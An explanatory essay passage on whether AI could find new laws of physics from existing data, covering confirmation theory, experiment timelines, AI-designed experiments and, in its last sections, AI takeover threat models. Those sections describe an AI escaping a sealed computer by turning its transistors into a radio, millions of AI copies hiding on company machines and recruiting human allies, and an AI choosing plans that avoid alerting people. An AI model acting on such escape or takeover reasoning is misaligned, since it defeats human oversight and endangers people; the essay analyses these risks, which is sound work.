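Retrodiction, or explaining a result that was already known, is evidence for a theory, but it is weaker evidence if the result helped the theorist choose the theory, as Mercury's orbit helped Einstein. This is a particular problem for an AI that has read every published result, because any of them could have influenced its choice.

In 1951 Friedrich Lenz pointed out that 6π⁵ matches the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's, which physicists had then measured as 1836.12 ± 0.05. The formula has no adjustable constants, and a match this close provides roughly 14 bits of evidence. But a program can easily write tens of thousands of formulas as short as 6π⁵, so one of them is quite likely to match by luck. Physicists have since measured the ratio as 1836.1527, which differs from 6π⁵ (1836.1181) by far more than the remaining error.

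Archived data allow a stricter test. Researchers withhold part of an archive, and the AI writes down its law and predictions before anyone compares them with the withheld data. This goes beyond internet text but requires no new measurements. CERN, for example, has publicly released large sets of collision records. For the test to be fair, the AI must not have read papers that report results from the withheld data. It also can't test a million laws on the same data, or about 1,000 wrong ones will again pass a 1-in-1,000 test.

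Records hidden from the AI can share a fault with the records it has seen. OPERA's cable was badly connected throughout 2009, 2010 and 2011, and the results from those three years agreed. If an AI had formed a law of faster-than-light neutrinos from the 2009 and 2010 data, then tested it on the hidden 2011 data, the law would have passed. Records from a different instrument would have been a much better test.

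### Dawid against Ellis and Silk

String theory replaces point-like particles with tiny vibrating strings and includes gravity. No experiment has confirmed it, yet many of the people who work on it think it is probably on the right track. The philosopher Richard Dawid thinks they may have good reasons. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, sets out three arguments that could support a theory without a test of its predictions:

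- Physicists have searched hard for an alternative and found none.
- Earlier theories of the same kind, with no known alternative, usually turned out to be right.
- The theory explains things that nobody designed it to explain.

Each of these is a reason to think that few theories could fit the known facts. If so, the one physicists have found is more likely to be correct. By "correct", Dawid means only that the theory agrees with every possible measurement within a certain range, such as up to a certain energy. He thinks this is easier to defend than saying the theory is true.

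Dawid admits that physicists may have found no alternative to a theory because they weren't clever enough. If there is a 10% chance that no good alternative exists, and physicists would miss an existing one half the time, a failed search raises that chance to only 18%. If a more thorough search would miss an alternative 5% of the time, its failure raises the chance from 10% to 69%. An AI might therefore strengthen the case for a theory without new data by searching much harder for alternatives, but it would have to show that it is good at finding them.

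Dawid responds to the worry that physicists may not be clever enough to find rival theories by pointing to the record of earlier theories. If theories without known rivals have usually succeeded, physicists are probably good at noticing the rivals that exist. His strongest example is the Higgs mechanism, which nearly all particle physicists trusted before anyone found the particle. *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) argues that general relativity fits this record poorly, because Einstein checked his theory against Mercury's orbit as he developed it, and rival theories were in circulation. No experiment has yet confirmed a fundamental law proposed by an AI, so an AI cannot yet cite its own record in this way.

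In *Defend the integrity of physics* (2014), the cosmologist George Ellis and the astrophysicist Joe Silk object to Dawid's earlier work. They accuse him of unfairly changing the standard for judging theories, and argue that a conclusion can follow from mathematics without applying to the real world. They cite SU(5) and the steady-state theory as beautiful, simple theories that experiments proved wrong. They also write, "We cannot know that there are no alternative theories." Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival approach to quantum gravity, adds in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that string theory does have alternatives, and that people tend to collect arguments for what they already believe.

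Part of this dispute is about the word "confirmation". Physicists usually take it to mean that a theory has passed its tests beyond reasonable doubt. Dawid uses it as many philosophers do, for anything that makes a theory more probable. He writes that no theory in any science has been conclusively confirmed without empirical evidence, and he doesn't expect this to change in physics. So when Ellis and Silk say he wants string theory "taken to be valid", they are attacking a stronger position than the one he defends in 2017.

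They still disagree about how much trust in a theory Dawid's arguments can justify. He is right that a long, competent and unsuccessful search for rivals is evidence for a theory. But the Higgs mechanism belonged to a theory that had already passed many precise tests, and string theory has no such support. His arguments are probably much more reliable for a small step beyond tested physics than for a large one.

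### How much trust a law could earn

If several laws fit all the published data equally well, the data leave their relative odds unchanged. Suppose an AI has 50 theories of dark matter that fit equally well and that it considers equally plausible. It should give each one a probability of at most 2%, and less than that to allow for theories nobody has thought of. If one were instead much simpler than the others or had fewer adjustable constants, the AI could reasonably give it 10% or even 50%, though physicists with different priors might give it 1%.

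The prospects are better for effective laws. When many laboratories have published precise measurements of the same kind of material, an AI could find a regularity in some of the measurements and check it against the rest. If the regularity held across all the laboratories and their different instruments, physicists could justifiably be almost certain of it within the range the measurements cover. Results derived from accepted laws can be nearly as certain as the laws themselves, once someone has checked the reasoning.

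A fundamental law could also become highly probable from text alone if it explained enough numbers that physicists currently have to measure. Examples are the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, and the masses of the muon and the tau relative to the electron's. The muon and the tau are heavier relatives of the electron, and the fine-structure constant is known to about one part in a billion. Matching all three numbers to the last reliable digit would provide roughly 70 bits of evidence. Even if the AI had tried a trillion formulas, which would offset 40 bits, about 30 would remain. If the law also had no adjustable constants and agreed with the rest of physics, a probability above 99% would be reasonable before any new experiment.

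Physicists would still want to test such a law before building on it, in case the AI had tried more formulas than it reported or the law failed under conditions nobody had measured. For now the question is hypothetical, because no proposed law comes close to explaining those three numbers. An untested theory of dark matter or quantum gravity that merely fits what is already known usually deserves a probability of a few percent or less, until someone measures something that rival theories predict differently.

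## How quickly can a proposed law be tested?

Physicists have tested some proposed laws within months and others only after decades. The wait depends mainly on how much energy the test needs, how far away the source of the signal is, how often the event being observed happens and how long the equipment takes to build. An AI that proposed a law would face the same obstacles, though it might find a cheaper test than people would.

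### Seven months, 48 years and 99 years

Until 1956, most physicists assumed that the laws of nature have mirror symmetry, or parity, meaning that the mirror image of any possible process is also possible. In June that year, Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang questioned whether this held for the weak force. They went through the published experiments and found that none had tested it, so they proposed several that would.

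Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues tried one with radioactive cobalt. A mirror lying on the floor swaps up and down but doesn't change which way a top is spinning. So if the weak force had mirror symmetry, cobalt nuclei that all spun the same way about a vertical axis would send as many electrons up as down. Wu's team lined up the nuclei by cooling them to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero in a magnetic field. By early January 1957, about seven months after the proposal, they were sure that more electrons came out in one direction. When Leon Lederman heard of their early results, he and two colleagues confirmed the effect in four days by adapting an existing experiment at Columbia University's cyclotron.

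The Higgs boson took 48 years, from 1964 to 2012. Making a particle of mass m takes an energy of at least mc², and the theory didn't predict the mass, so physicists had to search through the energies that each new accelerator could reach. In a ring of magnets, a proton's maximum energy is roughly

energy in GeV = 0.3 × B × r

where B is the strength of the magnets in teslas and r is the radius of the curve in metres. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) has 8.3-tesla magnets and a radius of 2,800 metres, which gives about 7,000 GeV. Doubling the energy takes magnets twice as strong or a ring twice as large. CERN approved the LHC in 1994 and already had a tunnel for it, but the first high-energy collisions came only in 2010. Then the physicists had to wait for enough Higgs bosons, since only one collision in several billion makes one.

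Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and physicists first detected one in September 2015, using the LIGO detector. The wave came from two black holes that had merged about 1.3 billion light years away. It changed the lengths of LIGO's 4-kilometre arms by about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton. A merger a thousand times closer would have produced a wave a thousand times larger, but mergers are so rare that the nearest in any given year is very far away. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* notes that construction of LIGO began in 1994 and that the work included a four-year shutdown for improvements.

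### The next large experiments

Under plans that CERN published in 2024 and 2025, an upgraded LHC will start in 2030 and run until about 2041. It will produce many more collisions but at nearly the same energy. CERN's preferred successor to the LHC is the Future Circular Collider, which would be built in a new tunnel about 91 km long. CERN's member states expect to decide around 2028 whether to build it. The first version would start colliding electrons with positrons in the late 2040s, and a proton collider with several times the LHC's energy would follow in the same tunnel in the 2070s.

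New neutrino experiments are due sooner. Japan's Hyper-Kamiokande is due to start in 2028, and the American experiment DUNE should receive its neutrino beam around 2031. The European Space Agency plans to launch LISA in 2035 to detect gravitational waves using three spacecraft 2.5 million km apart.

Suppose an AI proposed a theory in 2027 that differed from the Standard Model only at ten times the LHC's energy. Under these plans, physicists could not test it directly for more than forty years. They might see an indirect effect sooner at lower energies, because heavy particles can slightly change how lighter ones behave, but the effect might be too small to measure.

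### A superconductor refuted in under a month

On July 22, 2023, a group in South Korea posted two preprints about LK-99, a compound of lead, phosphorus and oxygen with some copper added. They claimed it carried current without resistance at ordinary pressure and at temperatures up to about 127°C. This would have been a major discovery, because every known superconductor must be kept far below freezing to work at ordinary pressure.

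Supportive calculations appeared within about ten days. The physicist Sinéad Griffin calculated that if copper atoms replaced lead at one position in the crystal, some electrons would occupy "flat bands", in which they move slowly and affect each other strongly. Some superconductors have such bands. Griffin didn't claim that LK-99 was a superconductor, and her calculations also indicated that the copper would be more stable at a different position.

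The recipe called for common chemicals and about four days of baking, so laboratories around the world tried it at once. Some found that their samples half-floated above a magnet because they were slightly magnetic, which doesn't require superconductivity. Researchers in Beijing traced the sudden fall in resistance to copper sulfide, an impurity whose structure changes at about the same temperature. By mid-August a team at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart had grown pure crystals of LK-99 and found that they hardly conducted electricity.

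Superconductivity in LK-99 would have been a new effective regularity, since physicists already know the quantum rules for electrons in solids. An AI could expect equally quick answers about many materials. On August 1, an AI with only internet text would have had the Korean data and several encouraging calculations. It could reasonably have doubted the claim, since earlier claims of room-temperature superconductors had failed, but it couldn't have known about the copper sulfide in samples that nobody had yet examined.

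### If thinking took no time

An AI that thinks faster speeds up only the part of a project that consists of thinking. If thinking takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. The table applies it to a project that would take people ten years.

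| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1 years | 9.01 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 5.5 years | 5.05 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 1.09 years | 1 year |

If thinking takes up half of a ten-year project, even an AI that thinks instantly would need five years to finish it. Thinking ten times faster would already shorten the project to five and a half years, so any further speedup would save at most six months.

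LIGO shows how hard it is to choose p for a real discovery. Gravitational waves were detected 99 years after they were predicted, and building and improving the detector took about 21 of those years. Before construction began in 1994, physicists spent time thinking, but they also had to wait for other people to develop lasers, vacuum pumps and computers, which took experiments of their own. Even a perfect design for LIGO could not have been built in 1916. Counting all the time before 1994 as thinking would wrongly imply that an instant thinker could have cut the wait to 21 years, nearly five times shorter.

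The formula has a weakness, because it assumes that the experiments stay the same. Better thinking can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose 1,000 possible laws remain, all equally probable. A test with two possible results can rule out half of them at best, so finding the right one takes about ten tests. If the researchers can design tests with ten clearly different results, each of which would eliminate nine-tenths of the laws, three are enough. At six months each, one after another, the first plan takes five years and the second takes eighteen months. If the experimental part becomes r times faster, the speed-up is

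1 ÷ ((1 − p)/r + p/s)

and unlike the first formula it has no fixed ceiling.

Sometimes a law can be tested cheaply with existing equipment. Lederman needed only four days because he saw that he could use an existing machine. An existing telescope, the giant radio dish at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, also provided indirect evidence of gravitational waves 37 years before LIGO detected them. In 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor found two dead stars orbiting each other, one of which sends out regular radio pulses. Within about four years, Taylor and his colleagues had timed the pulses at Arecibo well enough to show that the orbit was shrinking at roughly the rate expected if the stars were losing energy to gravitational waves. However, Hulse and Taylor had not known in advance that such a pair existed.

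### Experiments designed by AI

The best evidence that AI can find better experiments comes from the physicist Mario Krenn. Leong (2026), in *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined*, describes how Krenn's team got stuck designing a quantum experiment and left a program running overnight, which found a setup that worked. Krenn's programs are mostly search algorithms, not language models, and they look for arrangements of lasers, mirrors and detectors that produce a result the researchers specify.

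One of their designs concerns entanglement, a quantum link between particles that makes the results of measuring them depend on each other. In 1993 Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed a way to entangle two photons that had never met. Their method starts with two entangled pairs, A with B and C with D. A joint measurement on B and C destroys them and leaves A and D entangled. Krenn's group represented such experiments as networks of points and lines, and had a program called PyTheus adjust the network until the predicted result matched the desired one. PyTheus produced a simpler arrangement than Zeilinger's. Krenn told Quanta Magazine that at first he "was convinced that it must be wrong", but his team's mathematical analysis showed that it should work. A team led by Xiao-Song Ma of Nanjing University built the experiment and reported in December 2024 that it worked.

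Krenn and Champion write in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026) that laboratories have carried out many experiments designed by such programs. But people usually need weeks to understand why a new design works, which uses up some of the time saved in the search. The programs have also produced far more designs than laboratories have tested. *When AI meets quantum information* (2026), a review of the field, credits PyTheus alone with a hundred designs. More recently, a group led by Sören Arlt trained a language model to write blueprints for whole families of experiments, as Gragera Garcés reports in *Meta-design* (2026).

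The potential savings are greater for gravitational-wave detectors. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, point out that ten optical parts can be connected in more than 100 million ways, too many to examine one by one. They built a template, a grid of mirrors and beam splitters with up to several hundred adjustable numbers. Some settings make a part perfectly transparent, which in effect removes it, so a program can move between layouts by changing the numbers smoothly. The program ran a thousand searches in parallel, kept the best results, and tried deleting parts that made no difference. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, it found 50 layouts that beat the researchers' baseline, an optimised version of a planned LIGO upgrade called Voyager.

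The best detector layout for studying what happens just after two neutron stars merge was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the baseline, so it could pick up the same event from 4.1 times as far away. The volume of space a detector covers grows with the cube of that distance, and 4.1³ is about 69. The new layout would therefore observe about 69 times as many events, collecting in about a year what the baseline would collect in 69 years. Faster thinking alone could not have produced this reduction in testing time.

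However, Krenn and colleagues obtained these figures by simulation, and nobody has reported building one of the detectors. Their main comparisons include quantum noise and laser imperfections, and an appendix covers noise from heat separately. They think most of the designs could fit into LIGO's existing sites without extreme changes. Rana Adhikari, one of the three, estimates that another AI idea, a 3-kilometre ring that circulates light before it reaches the sensor, would have made LIGO 10 to 15% more sensitive if its builders had known of it. The idea probably relies on principles that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment. The AI had found a use for neglected theory, much as Swanson did with neglected medical papers, but engineers still have to test whether the ring works.

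### Automated laboratories

AI systems have also begun to run equipment. *Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), from the University of Maryland, describes six projects in which physicists worked with AI agents. In one, an agent helped set up a real NMR spectrometer, an instrument that identifies atomic nuclei by the radio frequencies they respond to, and reached a precision of about 1 hertz. In another, the agents produced a method that uses blurry images to reconstruct the directions of tiny magnets in an array. The agents also designed a microwave device that was ready to manufacture but had not been built, and a sequence of control pulses that performed more than ten times better, though only in simulation.

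In chemistry and biology, robots can already run many rounds of an experiment with little human help, but automation also makes it easier to produce mistakes quickly. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and argued that the software had misidentified many of the materials and that none was new.

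Particle physicists hope to apply similar methods to much larger machines. *Building an AI-native Research Ecosystem for Experimental Particle Physics* (2026) proposes that AI optimise detector designs, robots assemble and check the modules, and automated test stands feed the results into the next design. *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) presents an agent for the design step. It suggests changes to a detector's shape or materials, tests them in fast, approximate simulations, and runs slower, more accurate simulations on the most promising ones.

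These tools could plausibly take years off the time needed to build a detector. They would do less to speed up the construction of a 91-km tunnel, and they would not change the rate at which atomic nuclei decay. If a tonne of germanium produces one interesting decay every two years, physicists who want to see ten in that time have to buy ten tonnes, purify it and shield it from other radiation.

### What simulation can replace

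Simulations run much faster than most experiments, and an AI could run millions of them at once. But a simulation calculates only the consequences of the laws its programmers put into it. The software that Krenn and colleagues used applies accepted physics to calculate how light behaves in an interferometer, so it can compare detectors reliably, but running it more times would not reveal that accepted physics is wrong.

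The same is true of a new particle. A simulated collision contains only Standard Model particles unless a programmer adds another, which then behaves as the programmer assumed. An AI could simulate fifty theories of dark matter to learn where their predictions differ, which would help it choose an experiment, but it could not learn from the simulations which theory is true.

Where physicists do know the laws, simulation can replace much laboratory work and even lead to new effective laws. The AI's formula for how densely dark matter clumps together, for example, came from simulated universes. Quanta Magazine reports that it fits the data better than a formula people had devised, though the physicist Kyle Cranmer says it lacks "the story about how you get there". The AI's formula applies to the real universe only if the simulations model dark matter correctly.

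Knowing the laws isn't always enough either, because exact calculations for a large number of electrons are far beyond any computer. The LK-99 calculations relied on standard approximations and an assumption about where the copper atoms were. A good experimenter must notice when such a model has gone wrong. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a test of this skill called SciResearch-Eval, in which an AI measures how a material conducts heat. The AI can use a simulator, but the simulator may be too coarse or physically wrong. The AI has to design its own experiments and give a range for each answer, so it gains nothing by trusting the simulator blindly.

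### Kelly's "thinkism" and Amodei's bottlenecks

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the best-known case against rapid discovery in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog *The Technium*. He calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He argues that nobody could work out how cells age by reading every paper on the subject, because the necessary experiments haven't been done and living things take time to respond. On particle physics, he writes that even if physicists were a thousand times smarter, "without a Collider, they will know nothing new". He adds that however fast a simulation runs, checking it against the real thing takes calendar time.

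Kelly's remark about colliders is too strong. Physicists and AI derived a new result, the gluon formula, without one. His remark is much closer to the truth for fundamental laws whose predictions differ only at high energies. He also mocks the idea in his essay that an AI could quickly solve protein folding. In 2020 AlphaFold largely solved one part of that problem, predicting a protein's shape, by learning from more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had measured over about fifty years. So Kelly underestimated what an AI could learn from existing data, though that data came from the kind of slow experiments he had in mind.

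After Kelly reposted *Thinkism*, a reader objected that scientists now use digital twins, detailed computer models of real systems, and that experimenting on the model is a form of thinking. The objection works for an aircraft engine because engineers know the relevant physics. But a digital twin of dark matter would only show what follows from its programmers' guess about the physics.

Kelly has since become more impressed by what AI can learn from text. The Technium's *Why Are LLMs Smart?* argues that human writing contains human reasoning, and that language models have extracted it, to the surprise of the people who built them. In *Three Modes of Cognition*, Kelly (2026) says their book knowledge already greatly exceeds that of humans, but he thinks they still lack a sense of the physical world and the ability to keep learning from their mistakes. Neither piece withdraws his original argument,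 which was about missing data and would apply equally to an AI that also had those two abilities.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei takes a position between Kelly's and the belief in instant transformation. He asks how much extra intelligence helps with a task when something else is in short supply, just as more pilots add little to an air force with too few planes. He lists five limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human rules and institutions, and the laws of physics. His example of missing data is particle physics, so he doubts superintelligence would help that field much.

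Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen over time, because an AI can invent new instruments and find ways around slow procedures. In biology, he thinks the most important discoveries, such as new measurement techniques, could come at least ten times faster. He points out that the same few people often make several such discoveries, and that many could have come years earlier. For example, scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes.

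Physics has had similar delays. Nobody tested mirror symmetry in the weak force until Lee and Yang noticed the gap, although the necessary equipment had existed for some years. Politics caused some of the delay in finding the Higgs boson. In 1993 the US Congress cancelled a collider in Texas with almost three times the LHC's design energy, after workers had dug part of the tunnel. That collider would probably have found the particle years earlier. An AI might have designed a cheaper machine, but somebody would still have had to persuade Congress to pay for it. In *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, cpwalker argues that faster discovery in science generally depends on institutions as well as intelligence.

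Some of Amodei's critics think he gives the bottlenecks too much weight, since a far more intelligent system might find a way past them. This objection is reasonable for superintelligence but weaker for a human-level AI, because human experts have been trying to get past the same bottlenecks for decades. Thousands of fast copies would try more ideas, however.

Amodei's more recent statements are mostly about when such AI will arrive. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his earlier definition of powerful AI. Fortune (2026) reports that in January he thought it could appear within one to two years. In February he told Dwarkesh Patel he was 90% confident of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. If it arrives by early 2028, the AIs working on particle physics will have to use existing LHC data for about two years, because the collider is not due to restart until 2030.

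## Do scenarios of AI catastrophe depend on new physics?

Scenarios of AI catastrophe mostly do not depend on new physics. An AI that knew laws of nature unknown to people would be harder to guard against, but the best-known scenarios rely on known physics, and one of the most detailed assumes AIs no more capable than human experts.

### An air conditioner in the 11th century

The case for worrying about new physics is that knowledge gives power. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, writes that as people understand the world more deeply, they become more able both to improve it and to damage it. If only an AI had the new understanding, nobody else would know what it made possible or be able to plan for it.

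Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines people of the 11th century who want to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces. But if someone showed them a sketch of an air conditioner, without running or explaining it, they wouldn't see why it was a good idea, because nobody then knew how pressure affects temperature. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, and lets the heat escape outdoors. The fluid then expands and becomes cold enough to cool the room. Yudkowsky calls an agent strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that we don't and can use them to make plans that we wouldn't recognise in advance as likely to succeed.

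A companion page, *Strong uncontainability*, moves the story to the 10th century, where someone imagines the exact blueprint by chance. Even that person would not expect the machine to cool anything. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky used the example of a schematic sent back 1,000 years to explain what he means by magic. According to a summary by TwinMind, an AI service, he meant that you can know exactly what someone is doing and still not understand how it produces the result.

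In this comparison, the people who send the drawing know that the machine works because others have built and run it. *The Air of Superiority* (Smith, 2019) dates the invention of air conditioning to 1902. Engineers had by then been making refrigerating machines on the same principle for decades. An AI with only internet text would be more like an 11th-century scholar who had worked out the drawing alone and never seen a compressor. The scholar might be right, but would have trouble telling that drawing from plausible drawings of machines that don't work.

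*Strong uncontainability* also argues from history that we are unlikely to be the first generation to know the true laws of nature. People in the 10th century had the same kind of brain as people in the 20th, yet they could not have foreseen what their descendants would do. The conclusion is almost certainly right, since nobody can yet explain dark matter. But the missing laws may have little practical use. Quantum theory led to transistors and lasers because it explained the atoms in everyday materials, which earlier physics could not. Dark matter passes through everyday materials with almost no effect, so it is hard to see what anyone could build with a theory of it. Any new law also has to agree with existing measurements of ordinary matter. The page itself gives chemistry as an example of a well-understood subject, where even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to turn lead into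 gold with ordinary reagents.

The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) uses a chimp in a tree to answer those who say that intelligence can't make impossible things possible. The chimp might feel safe from people because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters, and the podcast's point is that a far less intelligent mind can't tell what is impossible. But people made arrows and ladders thousands of years before anyone wrote down a law of motion, so engineering would surprise the chimp even without a new law of physics.

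The same is true of an example that Yudkowsky mentions in passing, in which an AI on a sealed computer reaches the internet by switching its transistors so that they act as a radio. Few people would think of that, but it relies on 19th-century physics. He also points out that an AI doesn't have to be smarter than people to surprise them, since it might search among plans that people find hard to think about and still be less competent than they are overall. Human-level AIs could therefore be unpredictable too, with or without new physics.

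### Acting on an untested law

A law that nobody has tested is a poor basis for a plan. Suppose a human-level AI has derived a theory from published papers and gives it a 5% chance of being right. A plan that works only if the theory is true will fail at least 95% of the time. A plan that needs three independent guesses to be right, each with a 10% chance, would work about once in a thousand attempts. The AI might not get a second attempt, because a failure could alert people to its plan. An AI competent enough to be dangerous would presumably prefer a plan based on known physics, if it had one.

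Otherwise the AI would have to test the theory first, which takes equipment, people and time. Even the quick test of mirror symmetry took about seven months. An AI without a laboratory has to persuade someone to run the test, and that person may ask what it is for.

This protection is limited. A laboratory that already runs many AI-designed experiments might not question another. The delay helps only if someone uses it to find out what is being tested and is willing to stop the experiment.

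### How much is left in the existing data?

Readers argued about experiments in the comments on one copy of Rob Bensinger's essay on AGI ruin, which MIRI published in 2023. The first of them asked how an AI could do new science without touching the physical world. It might propose thousands of high-temperature superconductors, he wrote, but somebody would have to make the materials to learn which worked. He reasoned that the AI's advantage in knowledge would then grow only as fast as experiments could be done, which might give people more time to make AI safe.

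A defender of the essay answered that the AI could also read papers and draw conclusions that people had missed. He expected there to be "a ton of useful stuff" in data already on the internet. But he agreed that needing experiments would probably delay a catastrophe, perhaps by months, and that a cautious AI project might refuse to let its system run many of them. He thought refusing would also have a downside, because the most promising ways to prevent a catastrophe also involved AIs doing large numbers of physical experiments.

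The first reader then offered AlphaFold as an example for the opposing view. Data on protein shapes had been available for years before anyone could predict the shapes accurately. He asked how much more an AI could learn from data that nobody had collected with its hypotheses in mind, and whether that would be enough to give it a decisive advantage over humanity.

Nobody in the exchange could quantify this. One participant said that learning anything new requires an experiment, which is too strong. Einstein had good reason to prefer general relativity before anyone made a new measurement, and physicists have checked the gluon formula with algebra. The same participant more plausibly doubted that existing data could reveal what dark matter is and whether it can be used for anything. Another thought that a sufficiently intelligent system could form accurate beliefs from other people's evidence,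 but that it was hard to know how much the lack of its own experiments would limit it.

AlphaFold is much better evidence for the defender's claim about useful knowledge than for a claim about new laws, because proteins obey known physics. An AI might find a lot of this kind of knowledge in existing data without learning anything about dark matter or quantum gravity. Some of it could be dangerous, so the limits on discovering fundamental laws don't determine how much harm an AI could do with published information.

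### Three hundred million copies

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could overpower humanity because there could be so many of them. He accepts that a superintelligence might invent technology nobody could resist, but he thinks the danger exists even without superintelligence. Karnofsky co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, now works on safety policy at Anthropic.

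His estimate starts from the fact that developing an AI takes far more computing than running it. He uses figures based on a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing a human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. On these figures, training the AI takes about 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

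The company that trained the AI could therefore use the same computers to run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky compares this with 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces. Since the copies wouldn't sleep, they would work as many hours that year as about 1.3 billion full-time employees.

The copies could add to that starting number by earning money to rent more hardware, or by finding ways to run more copies on the hardware they had. Karnofsky thinks there could quickly be billions of them. They would do research, including military research, but with the skills of good human scientists and engineers. The argument doesn't depend on unknown laws of physics.

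The figures are rough, and Karnofsky chose them to fit an AI that arrives around 2036. If running each copy took ten times as much computing and training took the same amount, there would be 30 million copies. That is still a very large workforce, so the argument doesn't depend on the exact number.

Karnofsky agrees that people trying to switch the computers off would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects that the AIs could find human allies, rent property through them, or hide their activity on a company's own machines. When people ask how AIs could be dangerous without bodies, he compares them to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet, which he thinks should worry us. If many rival companies and governments had their own AIs, that would help only if the AIs didn't cooperate with one another. He expects some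 warning signs, but notes that revolutions can go from quiet to open fighting very quickly once people see a chance to win.

The weakest part of Karnofsky's argument is the assumption that the AIs would act together against people. He knows this and leaves it for later, asking readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that do so. His argument therefore covers only what such AIs could do, and the probability of a catastrophe also depends on whether anyone builds them. He was still making the case a year later, judging by the title of Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over even if they're no smarter than humans*.

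Yudkowsky's own scenario doesn't need new physics either. In Bankless' *Full Transcript* of a 2023 podcast interview, he describes a disaster in which an AI uses technology that nobody has built but that he believes known physical laws allow. He says an AI about as smart as himself might do this, and a smarter one might think of a better way. The scenario doesn't depend on his claim that a superintelligence could come up with general relativity from a falling apple.

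### New laws and new engineering

Much of the confusion comes from treating new engineering as new physics. An air conditioner would have relied on unknown laws in the 11th century, but when it was invented in 1902, it used laws engineers already knew. Engineers sometimes don't even need to know the laws their machines rely on. Thomas Newcomen built a steam engine in 1712, more than a century before physicists wrote down the laws of thermodynamics, and he could tell that it worked because it pumped water out of a mine.

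An engineer who stays within known laws avoids the two most serious obstacles to finding fundamental ones. Fifty theories of dark matter might fit the published data equally well, but they would all predict the same behavior for steel, so a bridge designer doesn't have to choose among them. Building a better engine or battery also doesn't require knowing what happens at energies that no collider can reach.

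Other limits still apply. Engineers can't calculate exactly how most materials behave, and real samples can contain unexpected impurities, such as the copper sulfide in LK-99. One commenter on Bensinger's essay doubted scenarios like Yudkowsky's because they thought the chemistry was too hard to simulate. So an AI that designed a new machine would probably have to build it, watch it fail and try again. Another commenter noted that the first factory would take time to build. But engineers can usually run smaller and quicker tests than particle physicists can, and they can learn from a partial success. Newcomen's steam engine was worth buying even though it wasted about 99% of the heat from its coal.

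Software is the main exception, because an AI can write, run and correct a program in minutes, without a laboratory or a delivery of parts. Persuasion needs no laboratory either. *Strong uncontainability* cites human psychology as a subject where people should expect surprises, since it is complicated and people have often discovered weaknesses in it that nobody had predicted. An AI that talks to millions of users could try many approaches, though its developers could read the conversations. The limits that make a new theory of gravity slow to establish are very weak evidence of how fast an AI could improve at programming or persuasion.

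Engineering also has physical limits. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI doom* questions how far new engineering could soon take computers beyond the brain's efficiency. A reader replied that a superintelligence could make "a brain the size of a factory". A human brain uses about 20 watts, so a one-gigawatt power station could power 50 million of them. If computers needed ten times as much energy as brains, the same station could still run 5 million human-level minds. Greater scale can make up for a lack of clever engineering, as it does in Karnofsky's argument, though large data centres and power stations are hard to hide.

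### What doubt about new physics implies for overall risk

How much this doubt should lower someone's estimate of the overall risk depends on how much of the estimate rested on new physics. Imagine a person who gives a 1% chance to a catastrophe through new physics and a 10% chance to one by other routes. If the two are independent, the total is

1 − (0.99 × 0.90) = 0.109

or about 11%. If she decides that the new-physics route is impossible, her estimate falls only to 10%. Someone else might start with 8% for new physics and 2% for everything else, which gives a total of about 10%. Ruling out new physics would lower his estimate to 2%. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

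Most AI-risk writers are closer to the first person. Bensinger writes that not all of his claims have to be true for the probability of catastrophe to be high, and he includes engineering, chemistry and computing in the power of science, along with fundamental physics. Refuting the claim that a human-level AI could discover new laws of physics from text alone would therefore rule out one of his possible routes to catastrophe, but most of his argument would be unaffected. It also would not settle what a later superintelligence could discover.

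The existence of other routes to catastrophe is also not evidence that one is likely. Each route needs its own support, and people can doubt it for reasons unrelated to physics. *The bullseye framework*, for example, argues against AI doom on the grounds that an AI may be brilliant at some things and badly flawed at others. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories, and they did not harm his chess. An AI might similarly have serious flaws in tasks its developers never trained it for, such as taking over the world. A reader replied that developers might well train an AI in many of the relevant skills, including strategic planning and getting people to do what it wants. This dispute depends little on whether any laws of physics remain to be discovered.

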